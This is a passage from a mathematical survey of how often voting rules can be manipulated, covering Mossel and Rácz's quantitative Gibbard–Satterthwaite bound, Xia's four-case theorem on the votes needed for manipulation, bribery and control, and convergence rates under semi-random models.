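Neutrality conflicts with anonymity, the requirement that a rule treat all voters equally, for some numbers of voters n. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the tally unchanged, so an anonymous rule must elect the same candidate as before, while a neutral rule must elect a different one. No rule is both anonymous and neutral with three alternatives if n is a multiple of three, or with four alternatives if n is even. Plurality and Borda usually break ties alphabetically, which violates neutrality, so the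 theorem for neutral rules does not cover them in that form.

Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed the neutrality condition in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. They also had in mind less common cases, such as a candidate who is on the ballot but cannot legally take office. For example, a dead man received 828 votes in the 2010 New York State Senate elections.

Without neutrality, the second step of the proof may produce only boundaries that share an alternative, such as A–B and A–C. Mossel and Rácz therefore group the profiles by which voters prefer A to B, and separately by which voters prefer A to C. Suppose first that many A–B groups lie almost entirely on the A–B boundary, and many A–C groups almost entirely on the A–C boundary. A voter's preference between A and B has a correlation of 1/3 with their preference between A and C. An inequality called reverse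 hypercontractivity then implies that if a condition on the voters' A–B preferences and a condition on their A–C preferences each hold with probability at least δ, both hold together with probability at least δ³. So profiles in which one voter can change the winner from A to B and another can change it from A to C are not too rare, and the two-voter argument applies again.

If instead most of the boundary lies in groups that it only partly fills, the boundary has a large edge inside those groups. At that edge, either a manipulable profile is nearby or one voter acts as a dictator while the other ballots stay fixed. The rule as a whole is far from a dictatorship, so Mossel and Rácz handle the second case by looking at where that voter stops being a dictator.

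Their final theorem covers every rule with m ≥ 3 alternatives that is ε-far from the non-manipulable rules. Under IC, the frequency of manipulability for one voter is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

For fixed m and ε, this bound is of order n⁻⁶⁷. Most of the exponent comes from one late step in the proof. The main argument applies only to rules far from a larger family, which contains every rule that depends on one voter or has at most two possible winners. Some rules in this family are easy to manipulate, such as one that elects voter 1's least preferred candidate. For a rule at distance α from the larger family, the bound is α⁵/(10⁹n⁷m⁴⁶).

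Mossel and Rácz then show that a rule at distance ε from the truly non-manipulable rules either has many manipulable profiles or has α of at least ε³/(10⁶n¹²m²⁴). Substituting this for α raises n¹² to the fifth power, giving n⁶⁰, and the original n⁷ brings the exponent to 67. The exponent of m becomes 5 × 24 + 46 = 166. Mossel and Rácz say that the bounds are not tight and that they do not believe their techniques can make them tight.

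### What the bound rules out

The theorem rules out exponentially rare manipulation under IC for any sequence of rules that stays a fixed distance from the non-manipulable ones, because 2⁻ⁿ falls below any fixed power of 1/n once n is large enough. For three alternatives and ε = 1/3, however, 2⁻ⁿ drops below the proven bound only at about 1,100 voters.

The bound is nearly uninformative about any particular electorate. For plurality with three candidates and 10,000 voters, it guarantees a frequency of about 10⁻³⁹³, whereas the true figure is about 1.5%. Mossel (2020) nevertheless writes in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that the quantitative theorems show that "manipulation is easy on average". This is defensible in the computational sense. Randomly reordering four neighbouring alternatives on a random voter's ballot succeeds with a probability that is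 at least polynomial in 1/n and 1/m, so a rule cannot make every manipulation computationally hard to find. But a polynomially small probability can still be too small to matter in practice, and Friedgut and colleagues point out that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation.

The theorem also depends on IC. No such bound can hold for every distribution of votes, because for any rule some distribution puts all the probability on profiles nobody can manipulate. The bound also fails for less artificial distributions, since near-ties under plurality are exponentially rare in a lopsided electorate. The theorem therefore gives no information about how often one voter could manipulate a typical large political election.

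Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, avoid choosing a distribution by studying the worst case. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would always be enough to get that voter a result at least as good as the best lie. With n voters and m alternatives, the answer is n − 1 for IRV and about n/2 for plurality, but only m − 2 for Borda. No anonymous rule under which every alternative can win guarantees fewer than m − 2 copies for every size of electorate. The measure depends only on the worst profile, however rare, and ranks IRV far below Borda, although coalitions can manipulate IRV much less often under IC.

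### The gap that remained

According to Xia, the gap before 2023 was between n⁻⁶⁷ and 1/√n for scoring rules and IRV. The most general theorem leaves that gap, but more specialised results already gave better lower bounds for many rules. The last column of the table shows each rate for 10,000 voters without constants, so it indicates only the size of the gap.

| Rules covered, under IC | Alternatives | Lower bound | Rate at n = 10,000 |
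|---|---|---|---|
| Far from dictatorships and from two-winner rules | 3 | 1/n | 10⁻⁴ |
| Scoring rules, IRV, Copeland, Maximin | Any fixed number | 1/n | 10⁻⁴ |
| Neutral and far from dictatorships | 4 or more | 1/n³ | 10⁻¹² |
| Far from one-voter and two-winner rules | 3 or more | 1/n⁷ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| Far from the non-manipulable rules | 3 or more | 1/n⁶⁷ | 10⁻²⁶⁸ |

The upper bound of 1/√n corresponds to 10⁻² in the last column, so the uncertainty for the familiar rules was a factor of √n, or about 100 with 10,000 voters. For an arbitrary rule it was far larger, and nobody knew whether some unfamiliar rule might resist manipulation much better than plurality.

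Mossel and Rácz posed a version of this question for anonymous rules. Under plurality, the expected number of voters who could each manipulate alone is of order √n, and they asked whether any anonymous rule can bring it to a lower order.

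## The four-case theorem on the number of votes needed (2012)

Research on how often elections can be manipulated usually takes a coalition of a given size and estimates how often it can succeed. Another approach is to count the votes that someone would have to change, add or delete to get the result they want. Xia proved in 2012 that if the number of alternatives is fixed and n voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, this count is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite.

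Pritchard and Wilson's earlier linear program gives the whole distribution of the minimum coalition size, but only for scoring rules under IC. Xia and Conitzer's 2008 theorem applies to all generalized scoring rules, but only to coalitions that add their ballots to everyone else's, and its result for large coalitions holds only for some distributions. The 2012 theorem holds for almost any distribution, and it covers bribery and the adding or deleting of ballots as well as manipulation.

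### Vote operations

The theorem applies to integer generalized scoring rules, in which every ballot adds whole numbers to the K totals that determine the winner. Rules with fractional scores also qualify, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the order of the totals unchanged. Xia notes that every commonly studied generalized scoring rule can be written with whole numbers.

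The order of the totals determines the winner, so Xia represents each available action, called a vote operation, by a list of K whole numbers giving the change in each total. Under plurality with candidates a, b and c, moving a ballot from a to b is the operation (−1, +1, 0). Adding a ballot for c is (0, 0, +1), and deleting a ballot for a is (−1, 0, 0).

The same method works for rules whose totals are not candidates' scores. In McCune and Wilson's 19-voter election, the nine IRV totals are 6, 8, 5, 10, 9, 6, 13, 14 and 5. If a voter switches from ranking B over C over A to ranking C over B over A, the operation is (0, −1, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, +1). Two of these operations change the totals to 6, 6, 7, 10, 9, 6, 13, 12 and 7 and elect C, which is the two-voter manipulation already described.

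In general, an agent, who may be a coalition, a briber or a dishonest official, has T operations to choose from. Written as columns, they form a matrix Δ with K rows. If the agent uses the i-th operation vᵢ times, the totals change by Δv, at a cost of v₁ + … + v_T operations. Xia considers three goals:

- making a chosen alternative c win (a constructive goal);
- making c lose (a destructive goal);
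- changing the winner, whoever it is.

The number needed is the smallest number of operations that achieves the goal, or infinity if the goal is impossible. Making c lose and changing the winner are separate goals because the votes are random, so the winner isn't known in advance.

### Statement and examples

Fix the number of alternatives, an integer generalized scoring rule, a distribution π over rankings, a set of vote operations and one of the three goals. Let n voters draw their rankings independently from π. Then for every ε > 0 there is a constant β* > 1 such that, as n grows, the probabilities of these four events add up to more than 1 − ε:

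- the number needed is 0;
- it lies between √n/β* and β*√n;
- it lies between n/β* and β*n;
- it is infinite.

The number of votes needed therefore cannot typically grow at any other rate, such as log n or n^0.75. But a small ε can require a large β*. If β* is 20 and there are 10,000 voters, the range for order √n runs from 5 to 2,000 and the range for order n starts at 500, so a number such as 1,500 fits both. The ranges separate only when n exceeds β*⁴, which is 160,000 in this example. As with the square-root threshold, these orders cannot be used to classify an individual election.

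The minimum coalition size under plurality shows how the cases arise. In an election with n = 10,000 voters and an alphabetical tie-break, each voter ranks a over b over c with probability 40%, b over a over c with probability 40%, and c over b over a with probability 20%. Then a and b each get about 4,000 first places. The gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.8n), or 89 votes, and an average size of about 71.

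If a leads, the voters who rank c first can elect b by voting for b. There are about 2,000 of them, and the coalition needs one more member than a's lead to avoid a tie, so it typically has about 70. In nine out of ten such elections, a's lead is between 6 and 175 votes. With a million voters the average lead is about 710, ten times as large, so the coalition size needed is of order √n.

If b leads, no coalition can succeed, so the minimum coalition size is infinite. This is because every voter who prefers a to b already votes for a, and every voter who prefers c to b already votes for c. Since a and b are equally likely to lead, the same distribution gives a minimum size of order √n in about half of all elections and an infinite one in the other half.

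Now suppose the probabilities are 45% for a over b over c, 30% for b over c over a, and 25% for c over b over a. With 10,000 voters, candidate a leads b by about 1,500 votes, give or take 85. The smallest manipulation that changes the winner needs about 1,500 of the voters who rank c first to vote for b. Electing c would need about 2,000 of the voters who rank b first to vote for c. With a million voters, the smallest coalition has about 150,000 members, so its size is of order n.

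If 60% of voters rank a over b over c, candidate a has a majority of first places. At most 40% would prefer someone else, and even if all of them voted for the same rival, a would still win, so the number of votes needed is infinite.

The minimum coalition size is never 0, because a coalition has to replace the winner. The number of operations needed can be 0 when the agent has a fixed favourite, who may already be winning. In the example with 45%, the number needed to make that favourite win is almost always 0. In the example with 40%, it is 0 in about half of all elections.

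### Almost tied and far apart

The proof first sorts the pairs of totals into two kinds. Xia calls two totals "almost tied" if a ballot drawn from π adds the same amount to both on average. Otherwise they are far apart. In the example with 40%, the totals of a and b are almost tied, and c's total is far from both.

As in the near-tie argument, the Central Limit Theorem implies that the gap between two almost tied totals approximately follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ√n. Its size is therefore rarely more than a large multiple of √n or less than a small fraction of √n. The gap between far-apart totals is close to a fixed multiple of n.

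The number of pairs does not depend on n, so for any ε there is a constant β such that, for large n, the following holds with probability above 1 − ε. Every almost tied pair is between √n/β and β√n votes apart, and every other pair is between n/β and βn votes apart. In the example with 40%, these bounds hold with probability of about 95% when β = 20. In nearly all the exceptions, a and b finish within 5 votes of each other.

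This step fails in one situation, which Xia's statement of the theorem does not exclude. Suppose the rule is veto and every voter ranks c last, half with a first and half with b first. Nobody vetoes a or b, so their totals are equal in every election, σ is zero, and the tie-break elects a. A single voter who ranks b over a over c can elect b by vetoing a instead of c. The minimum coalition size is therefore 1 however large the electorate is, which fits none of the four cases.

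The theorem therefore requires that two almost tied totals receive different scores from at least one ranking that voters may hold. The step comes from Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (2012), whose theorem on typical margins assumes that every ranking has positive probability. For veto, that assumption prevents exact ties of this kind. Xia made the same assumption in 2023.

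### An integer program for each order

The rest of the proof takes a profile whose gaps all have the expected sizes and works out how many operations the agent needs. Take any order in which the K totals might finish, including ties. Let sᵢ be the i-th total before the agent acts, and let Δᵢ be the i-th row of Δ, which contains the effect of each operation on that total. The cheapest way to reach the target order is the solution of an integer program, which is to minimise v₁ + … + v_T subject to

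- (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)·v = sⱼ − sᵢ for every pair i, j that ties in the target order;
- (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)·v ≥ sⱼ − sᵢ + 1 for every pair with i above j;
- every vᵢ is a whole number and at least 0.

To find the number of votes needed to make c win, one solves this program for every order under which c wins and takes the smallest answer. If none of the programs has a solution, the number is infinite. Three totals can finish in 13 different orders, and the nine totals for three-candidate IRV can finish in about 7.1 million. The number of programs does not depend on the number of voters.

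Suppose the election with 40% gives 4,035 votes to a, 3,965 to b and 2,000 to c. The useful operation for a coalition backing b is (0, +1, −1), which moves a ballot from c to b. For the target order b, a, c, the program requires v ≥ 71, so 71 voters are enough. If a and b swap totals, the only voters who prefer a to b already rank a first. Changing their ballots can only lower a's total, so every program with a on top is infeasible.

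The programs have to include orders with ties. Random votes almost never produce an exact tie between two totals that vary independently, but an agent might create one deliberately, and the rule might then elect the agent's candidate. Xia calls this the main difficulty of the proof and the reason for using integer programs.

What remains is to relate the solution of a program to the size of the gaps. Xia uses a result from Cook, Gerards and colleagues (1986), in *Sensitivity Theorems in Integer Linear Programming*, on how far the solution of an integer program can move when only the numbers on the right-hand side change. If those numbers were all zero, the best solution would be to do nothing. Therefore, if the program has a solution at all, it has one in which no operation occurs more than

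N·M·(G + 2)

times. Here N is the number of operations available, G is the largest number on the right-hand side, and M is the largest determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix, ignoring signs in both cases. N and M depend on the target order and the operations, but not on the votes. The cost is therefore at most a constant times the largest gap that the program involves. In the plurality example, take only the one useful operation and only the constraint that puts b above a, the almost tied pair. N and M are then both 1 and the bound is 73, close to the true answer of 71.

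### From gaps to the four cases

If c already wins, the number of votes needed is 0. Otherwise, the number depends on whether the agent can make c win by rearranging only the almost tied totals.

Suppose c wins under some order that keeps every far-apart pair as expected, and the constraints for the almost tied pairs alone have a whole-number solution. The right-hand sides of those constraints are at most of order √n, so the agent needs at most C√n operations for some constant C. Each operation changes any gap by at most a constant d, so these operations change each far-apart gap by at most dC√n. This is less than n/β for large enough n, so the far-apart pairs keep their order and c wins. At least one pair has to change places, and every gap is at least √n/β, so the agent also needs at least √n/(βd) operations. The number of operations needed is therefore of order √n.

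Xia's text defines d from the scores on a single ballot, but d should be defined from the operations. Under plurality, for example, the scores on a ballot differ by at most 1, but moving a ballot from a to b changes the difference between their total scores by 2. Correcting the definition changes only the constant.

Now suppose the agent cannot reach any order of this kind but can reach some other order under which c wins. The agent then has to reverse or close a gap between far-apart totals, which takes at least n/(βd) operations. No gap exceeds βn, so by the sensitivity bound the agent needs at most a constant times n operations. Together, the two bounds show that the number needed is of order n.

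As printed, Xia's condition for this case requires that the agent cannot reach any order that doesn't rearrange the far-apart pairs, whether or not c wins under it. This is too strong because it excludes the example that needs 1,500 voters. With that example's probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, no totals are almost tied, and the agent reaches the expected order by doing nothing. The argument works if the condition covers only orders under which c wins.

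If no order that elects c can be reached, the number of votes needed is infinite. The same argument works for making c lose or changing the winner, using orders that elect somebody else. There are finitely many possible orders, so β* can be the largest of all the constants.

### Coalitions, bribery and vote control

To apply the theorem, one must list the operations that each kind of interference allows. In the table below, V stands for the new ballot, W for an existing one, and f(V) for the scores that V adds to the totals.

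| Problem | What the agent does | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by extra voters | Adds the ballots of a coalition to those of n other voters | f(V) |
| Bribery | Pays voters to change their ballots, so that c wins or loses | f(V) − f(W) |
| Margin of victory | Changes any ballots, so that the winner changes | f(V) − f(W) |
| Minimum coalition size | Has voters who prefer d to the winner change their own ballots, so that d wins | f(V) − f(W), where W ranks d above the winner |
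| Control by adding votes | Adds ballots from a given pool | f(V), where V is in the pool |
| Control by deleting votes | Removes existing ballots | −f(W) |

Extra voters can cast any ballots they like, so the theorem applies to them directly. The other problems need a further argument, because the integer programs don't limit how often each operation is used, but a real election has a limited number of ballots of each kind. For example, a briber cannot change 5,000 ballots of a kind that only 2,000 voters have cast.

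Xia accounts for the limited supply of votes by using the number needed with an unlimited supply as a lower bound on the true number. If this bound is 0 or infinite, the true number is the same. If it is of order √n, the limit has no effect in a large election, because every ranking with positive probability has a number of supporters proportional to n. If it is of order n, the supply may run out, which makes the goal impossible and the true number infinite. Otherwise the true number is also of order n, because it lies between the bound and the n ballots available. The same four cases remain, but some elections move from order n to infinity.

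Suppose that, in the last plurality example, the 40% of voters who do not rank a over b over c divide equally between b over c over a and c over b over a. Candidate a then has about 6,000 votes, and b and c have about 2,000 each. The integer program's solution moves 4,001 voters from c to b, which would leave c with a negative total. Only about 2,000 such voters exist, so the true number needed is infinite.

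The next table compares the number of votes needed to change the winner for typical totals among 10,000 voters. When adding votes, the agent can choose from 10,000 further ballots from the same distribution.

| Votes for a, b, c | Minimum coalition size | Margin of victory | Adding votes | Deleting votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,035, 3,965, 2,000 | 71 | 36 | 71 | 71 |
| 3,965, 4,035, 2,000 | Infinite | 35 | 70 | 70 |
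| 4,500, 3,000, 2,500 | 1,501 | 751 | 1,501 | 1,501 |
| 6,000, 2,000, 2,000 | Infinite | 2,001 | Infinite | 4,001 |

The margin of victory is about half the gap because the agent can take ballots from the leader, and each one closes the gap by two votes. A coalition cannot include the leader's supporters, so each member closes the gap by only one vote. The margin is therefore a lower bound on the minimum coalition size, but it can be far too low. In the second row, changing 35 ballots would alter the result, but no voter has any reason to change one.

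An agent may also combine methods, for example by bribing some voters and deleting the ballots of others. The same matrix then contains all the operations. The framework does not cover changes to the election itself, such as adding or removing candidates, entering near-copies of a candidate, splitting the voters into groups that vote separately, or changing the agenda.

### The margin of victory and election audits

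For rules with a single winner, computing the margin of victory is the same problem as finding the cheapest bribe that makes the current winner lose. People worried about bribery hope this computation is hard, but election auditors want it to be easy. According to Xia, at least thirty US states had reported problems with voting machines by 2007. Auditors compare a random sample of electronic votes with their paper copies and order a full recount if too many of them differ. They can check fewer ballots when the margin is larger.

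For plurality, the margin is half the difference between the two highest scores. Xia found efficient methods for all scoring rules and for the two-round rule. Under IRV, even deciding whether changing one ballot could alter the result is NP-complete if the number of candidates can grow. The exact margin is NP-hard to compute for Copeland and Maximin, though for Maximin an efficient method approximates it within a factor of two.

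Xia also proved a stronger theorem about the typical margin of victory. It assumes that every ranking has positive probability and that the rule is continuous, which roughly means that if every way of breaking a tie elects the same candidate, then the tie itself does too. Xia knew of no commonly studied generalized scoring rule that is not continuous. Under these assumptions, π determines whether the margin is of order √n or of order n, with probability close to 1. It is of order √n if different ways of breaking the almost tied totals lead to different winners, and of order n if they all lead to the same one. The four-case theorem does not require continuity and covers more kinds of interference, but it does not determine which case a given π produces.

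Xia regards the four-case theorem as further evidence that computational difficulty is a weak defence against strategic behaviour, because an agent learns something about the number of votes needed without any computation. But in the example with 40%, a coalition that knows only that the number is of order √n or infinite cannot tell whether it can succeed at all. Even if it can, whether 7 or 700 members are enough depends on constants that the theorem does not give. The integer programs are more useful in practice. They have the same number of variables and constraints however large the electorate is, so with few candidates a computer can find the exact number of votes needed even for a very large election.

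### A rule outside the theorem

The theorem does not extend to every rule that treats voters equally. Xia's counterexample is a majority rule for two alternatives, a and b, under which b wins if its lead over a is at least n^γ votes, for some fixed γ between 1/2 and 1, and a wins otherwise.

Suppose each voter chooses between a and b by a fair coin toss, and γ is 3/4. With 10,000 voters, b needs a lead of 1,000 votes to win, while the gap between the candidates has a standard deviation of only 100. Candidate a almost certainly wins, and about 500 voters, give or take 50, would have to switch for b to win. With a million voters, b needs a lead of 31,623, so about 15,800 would have to switch. The number of switches needed grows like n^0.75, so it rises from 5 to nearly 16 times √n but falls from 5% to 1.6% of the electorate.

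This rule is not a generalized scoring rule, because multiplying the electorate can change the winner. If 16 voters split 11 to 5 in favour of b, the lead of 6 is less than the required 16^0.75 = 8, so a wins. With 16 copies of each voter, the lead is 96 and the required lead is 64, so b wins. A two-thirds majority rule does not have this problem, because it compares b's votes with twice a's. Under that rule, if voters choose by coin toss, about a sixth of them would have to switch to change the winner. That number is of order n, consistent with the theorem.

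In a workshop version of the paper, Xia gave the counterexample for every γ between 0 and 1 except 1/2. In the full paper, Xia correctly restricts it to γ above 1/2. If γ is 1/4, b needs a lead of only 10 votes among 10,000 voters, which is small compared with the random gap of about 100. The rule then behaves almost like ordinary majority voting, and the number of voters who must switch to change the winner is of order √n.

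### Extension and limits

Xia's *Generalized Decision Scoring Rules* (2015) extended the framework to ballots of any form and to outcomes other than a single winner, such as a committee, a full ranking of the alternatives or a set of tied winners. The extended framework covers the Chamberlin–Courant rule, for example, which elects a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favorite member. The totals still determine the outcome, and the number of operations an agent needs to obtain a desired outcome falls into the same four cases.

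One of the two main limitations Xia acknowledged is that the 2012 theorem does not show which case is common. For some goals this is easy to work out. Under IC, the familiar rules treat the alternatives almost equally, so the number of votes needed is 0 with probability about 1/m for making a given c win and about (m − 1)/m for making c lose. Bribery is never impossible under these rules, because a briber with no spending limit can change every ballot.

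Xia did not know how often the minimum coalition size is infinite, but for some rules this is known from other results. With three candidates under IC, the limiting probability that the size is infinite is 0 for plurality and Borda, one half for veto, and about 83% for IRV. The remaining probability is for sizes of order √n. Under distributions that favour some candidates, the split depends on the details of the distribution, as the plurality examples show.

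The other limitation is that the theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not establish how many voters are needed for the four cases to be a good description. The Central Limit Theorem guarantees that the gaps eventually have the expected sizes, but not how many voters that takes. The later steps of the proof do give a minimum, because the operations that rearrange the almost tied totals must be too few to disturb the far-apart ones. With β = 20, d = 2 and the other constants as small as the proof allows, this minimum is about 2.6 million voters. It is very cautious, since the plurality examples already follow the predicted pattern with 10,000.

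## How fast the limits are reached (2012–2023)

Xia acknowledged in 2012 not knowing how fast the four-case theorem takes hold. A convergence rate is the speed at which a probability approaches its limit as n grows, but for manipulation the phrase can refer to three different things:

- how fast the probability that a coalition of a given size can manipulate falls towards zero;
- how fast the four cases become an accurate description of the number of votes needed;
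- how many voters a real election must have before either limit is a useful guide.

Xia's 2023 paper answers the question about the probability of manipulation for most familiar rules. The question about the four cases has a simpler answer, which requires only fair coin tosses.

### Exceptions to the four cases

Suppose again that n voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. Xia uses this example and notes that the gap between the candidates exceeds four standard deviations, or 4√n votes, less than 1% of the time. The proof also requires the gap to be larger than √n/β for some constant β. Xia does not calculate how often it is smaller, so that calculation follows.

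For large n, the gap divided by √n behaves like |Z|, where Z has a standard normal distribution. Therefore

P(gap ≤ √n/β) → P(|Z| ≤ 1/β) ≈ √(2/π)/β ≈ 0.8/β.

The limit does not depend on the number of voters, n, and is 3.99% for β = 20. Adding up the exact probabilities gives almost the same figure at every size. With 10,000 voters, the gap is at most 5 votes in 3.99% of elections, and with a million voters it is at most 50 votes in 4.07%. A gap of any fixed number of votes becomes rarer as the electorate grows, but the cut-off grows in proportion to √n, so the two effects cancel.

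For a fixed β, the probability that the gap has the expected size approaches about 1 − 0.8/β, not 1. Reducing the exceptions to 1% takes β = 80, and reducing them to 0.1% takes β = 800. But a larger β makes the statement vaguer. With a million voters and β = 800, "order √n" starts at 1.25 votes. For the exceptions to shrink like 1/√n, β would have to grow like √n, and the range would then always include a gap of one or two votes. The four-case theorem therefore has no convergence rate until β is fixed.

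Every election that a single voter could swing is among these exceptions once n is large. The theorem therefore does not show how common such elections are and could not replace the earlier work on single voters.

Only the lower end of each range needs a constant of 80. At the upper end 2.6 is enough, since the gap exceeds 2.6√n in less than 1% of elections. Using β = 80 at both ends makes the required electorate seem larger than it is, because the ranges for order √n and order n then separate only when n exceeds β⁴, or 41 million.

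The distribution of voters' preferences matters more. If each voter favours the first candidate with probability 51%, the expected lead is 0.02n votes, with a standard deviation of about √n. The expected lead grows in proportion to n, but in a small electorate the result is hard to distinguish from one where each voter is equally likely to favour either candidate.

| Voters | Expected lead with a 51% coin | Expected lead with a 50.1% coin |
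|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.06 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 2 standard deviations | 0.2 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 20 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |

With 10,000 voters, the weaker candidate wins about 2.3% of the time if each voter independently votes for the stronger candidate with probability 51%, and about 42% of the time if that probability is 50.1%. No number of voters is large enough to make the weaker candidate's chance of winning small for every distribution, because that probability can always be closer to 50%.

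### Berry–Esseen bounds

A theorem that Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved separately in the early 1940s shows how quickly the Central Limit Theorem takes effect. Suppose a sum has n independent terms with mean 0, variance σ² and average absolute cube ρ. Then for every x, the probability that the sum is at most xσ√n differs from the normal value Φ(x) by no more than

C·ρ/(σ³√n),

where C can be 0.48 if all the terms have the same distribution. For fair coins σ and ρ are both 1, so the error is at most 0.48/√n. This is nearly the best possible. When n is even, the distribution of the sum jumps at zero by the probability of an exact tie, 0.8/√n, and no smooth curve can be closer than half that jump.

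This gives the missing rate for the coin-toss electorate. The probability that the gap is at most √n/β depends on two values of the distribution, so it is within 0.96/√n of its limit. That is about one percentage point with 10,000 voters and a tenth of a point with a million. For a fixed β, the four-case description therefore becomes accurate quickly, apart from exceptions that have probability about 0.8/β.

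The bound can be weak when there are few terms. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) studies bodies in which states cast weighted votes, and reports values of the bound between 0.33 and 0.35 for three of the states. With a bound that large, the approximation could be wrong by a third of the probability scale, so it is of little use.

For rare events, the bound is too coarse even in a large electorate. The probability of an exact tie among 10,000 coin-tossing voters is 0.8%, and the bound gives an upper limit of 0.96%. That upper limit is good, but the bound gives no lower limit, since it is also consistent with a probability of zero. With the 51% coin and a million voters, the probability of a tie is around 10⁻⁹⁰, but the bound only places it below about 0.1%.

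The theorem has versions for several quantities at once, such as the shares of all m! rankings. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) applies one to an electorate in which random noise disturbs each ballot independently. The theorem requires the covariance matrix of the shares to be invertible. Because the shares add up to 1, the paper leaves out the last ranking to meet this requirement. The error is again at least of order 1/√n.

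*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) estimates the probability that k alternatives tie for first place, a question that had been open for most rules since Thierry Marchant posed it in 2001. Under IC, the probability for integer-valued scoring rules, IRV and Coombs is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or zero if no profile of n votes produces such a tie. A three-way tie thus has probability of order 1/n. For Borda with three candidates, a local limit calculation gives about 0.28/n, or 1 in 36,000 with 10,000 voters. An approximation with an error of order 1/√n is too coarse to estimate a probability this small, so Xia bounded the probability of each individual tally and counted the tallies that produce a tie.

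### A model with two adversaries

Xia's 2023 paper, *The Impact of a Coalition*, uses the same approach for manipulation. It also replaces IC with a much more flexible model. Xia starts with a set Π of distributions over rankings and generates a profile in three steps:

1. An adversary assigns each voter a distribution from Π. Different voters can get different ones.
2. Each voter independently draws a ranking from the assigned distribution.
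3. A second adversary looks at the result and may change up to a share ψ of the ballots.

Models that combine random draws with hostile choices are called semi-random. The last step comes from robust statistics, where it represents contaminated data. Setting ψ = 0 removes it. IC is the case where Π contains only the uniform distribution and ψ = 0. The quantity of interest is the maximum probability, over the adversaries' choices, that some coalition can manipulate by changing at most B votes.

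The adversaries represent the worst case for how the votes arise, not people trying to rig an election. The coalition acts only after the votes exist.

In Xia's example with three alternatives, Π contains two distributions. The first gives probability 1/4 to each of the rankings A over B over C, A over C over B, and B over C over A, and 1/12 to each of the other three. The second swaps these probabilities. Under Borda, if every voter has the first distribution, A's expected lead over B is n/6 points, and a lone voter's chance of manipulating shrinks exponentially. If every voter has the second, C has the same lead over B. But the adversary can give each distribution to half of the voters. The expected profile is then perfectly balanced and a lone voter's chance of manipulating is of order 1/√n, both as under IC.

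### Profiles as points

With three alternatives, a profile is a point with six whole-number coordinates, one for the number of voters with each ranking. A polyhedron is a region that a finite list of linear inequalities defines, such as all the profiles in which A has at least as many Borda points as B and more than C. Xia describes each way of influencing an election by four things:

- a source polyhedron, in which the old winner wins;
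- a target polyhedron, in which the new winner wins;
- a list of vote operations, each a change in the coordinates;
- a cost for each operation.

A profile is unstable if it lies in the source and operations within the budget can move it into the target. A coalition that wants to replace A with B as the Borda winner needs only two operations, as in Pritchard and Wilson's linear program. One changes ballots from B > A > C to B > C > A, and the other changes ballots from C > B > A to B > C > A. A rule usually needs several source–target pairs, one for each possible change of winner. The number of pairs does not grow with n, so the pair with the highest probability of instability determines the rate.

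Xia defines two sets of profiles, ignoring fixed numbers of votes such as the single vote that breaks a tie. C₀ contains the profiles where the source and target meet, so no budget is needed. C∞ contains the profiles in the source from which an unlimited budget can reach the target. Their dimensions are d₀ and d∞, and q is the number of coordinates.

In the Borda example, q is 6. C₀ contains the profiles in which A and B tie with at least as many points as C. The tie is one equation in six unknowns, so d₀ = 5. C∞ also contains profiles in which A is strictly ahead, and these fill a six-dimensional region, so d∞ = 6.

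### The four outcomes

If ψ = 0, the highest achievable probability of manipulation with budget B behaves in one of four ways, depending on the averages that the adversary can form from the distributions in Π.

| Outcome | Condition | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No profile of n voters is unstable | 0 |
| Exponentially small | Unstable profiles exist, but no average lies in C∞ | e^(−Θ(n)) |
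| Transition at √n | Unstable profiles exist and some average lies in C₀ | Θ(min{B + 1, √n}^(d∞ − d₀) / (√n)^(q − d₀)) |
| Transition at n | Unstable profiles exist and some average lies in C∞, but none in C₀ | e^(−Θ(n)) while B is below a threshold proportional to n; Θ((1/√n)^(q − d∞)) above it |

The transition occurs at √n because a random profile typically ends up about √n votes away from its expected position in every direction. Where the profile lands in the d₀ directions along C₀ does not matter, so each of these directions contributes a constant factor to the formula. In the d∞ − d₀ further directions where a budget helps, the profile must land within about B votes of C₀, which has probability of order B/√n for each direction. In the remaining q − d∞ directions, even an unlimited budget does not help, so the profile must land on an exact value, and each direction contributes a factor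 of 1/√n.

For Borda with three alternatives under IC, d∞ − d₀ = 1 and q − d₀ = 1. The formula becomes min{B + 1, √n}/√n, which for B ≥ 1 is of the same order as

min{B/√n, 1}.

This agrees with the direct calculation from Pritchard and Wilson's results, in which a small coalition of B voters succeeds with probability about 0.85B/√n.

The proof of the upper bound makes this multiplication precise. The lower bound is harder to prove because a region can have a large volume and still contain few points with whole-number coordinates. Xia first picks widely spaced points in the region, whose coordinates need not be whole numbers. Xia then uses the theorem of Cook and colleagues on integer programs, also used in 2012, to show that an unstable whole-number profile lies close to each point.

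### How the outcomes differ from the four cases of 2012

Xia's 2012 theorem fixes a high probability, 1 − ε, and gives the number of votes needed, while the similar 2023 theorem fixes the number of votes, B, and gives the probability of success. The cases in the 2012 theorem describe individual elections, so a single distribution can produce several of them. For example, under IC with three candidates and veto, the minimum coalition size is of order √n in half of all large elections and infinite in the other half. The outcomes in the 2023 theorem describe a whole electorate, and the same example has only one of them, a transition at √n.

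The table compares them for a coalition under plurality with three candidates. In the last two rows, a few voters hold each ranking that isn't needed to produce the stated first places.

| Electorate | Votes needed (2012) | Probability of success with B votes (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| IC | Order √n | Order min{B/√n, 1} |
| A has 45% of first places, B 30% and C 25%; nearly all of C's supporters prefer B to A | Order n | Exponentially small until B is near 0.15n, then close to 1 |
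| A has 60% of first places | Infinite | Exponentially small for every B |

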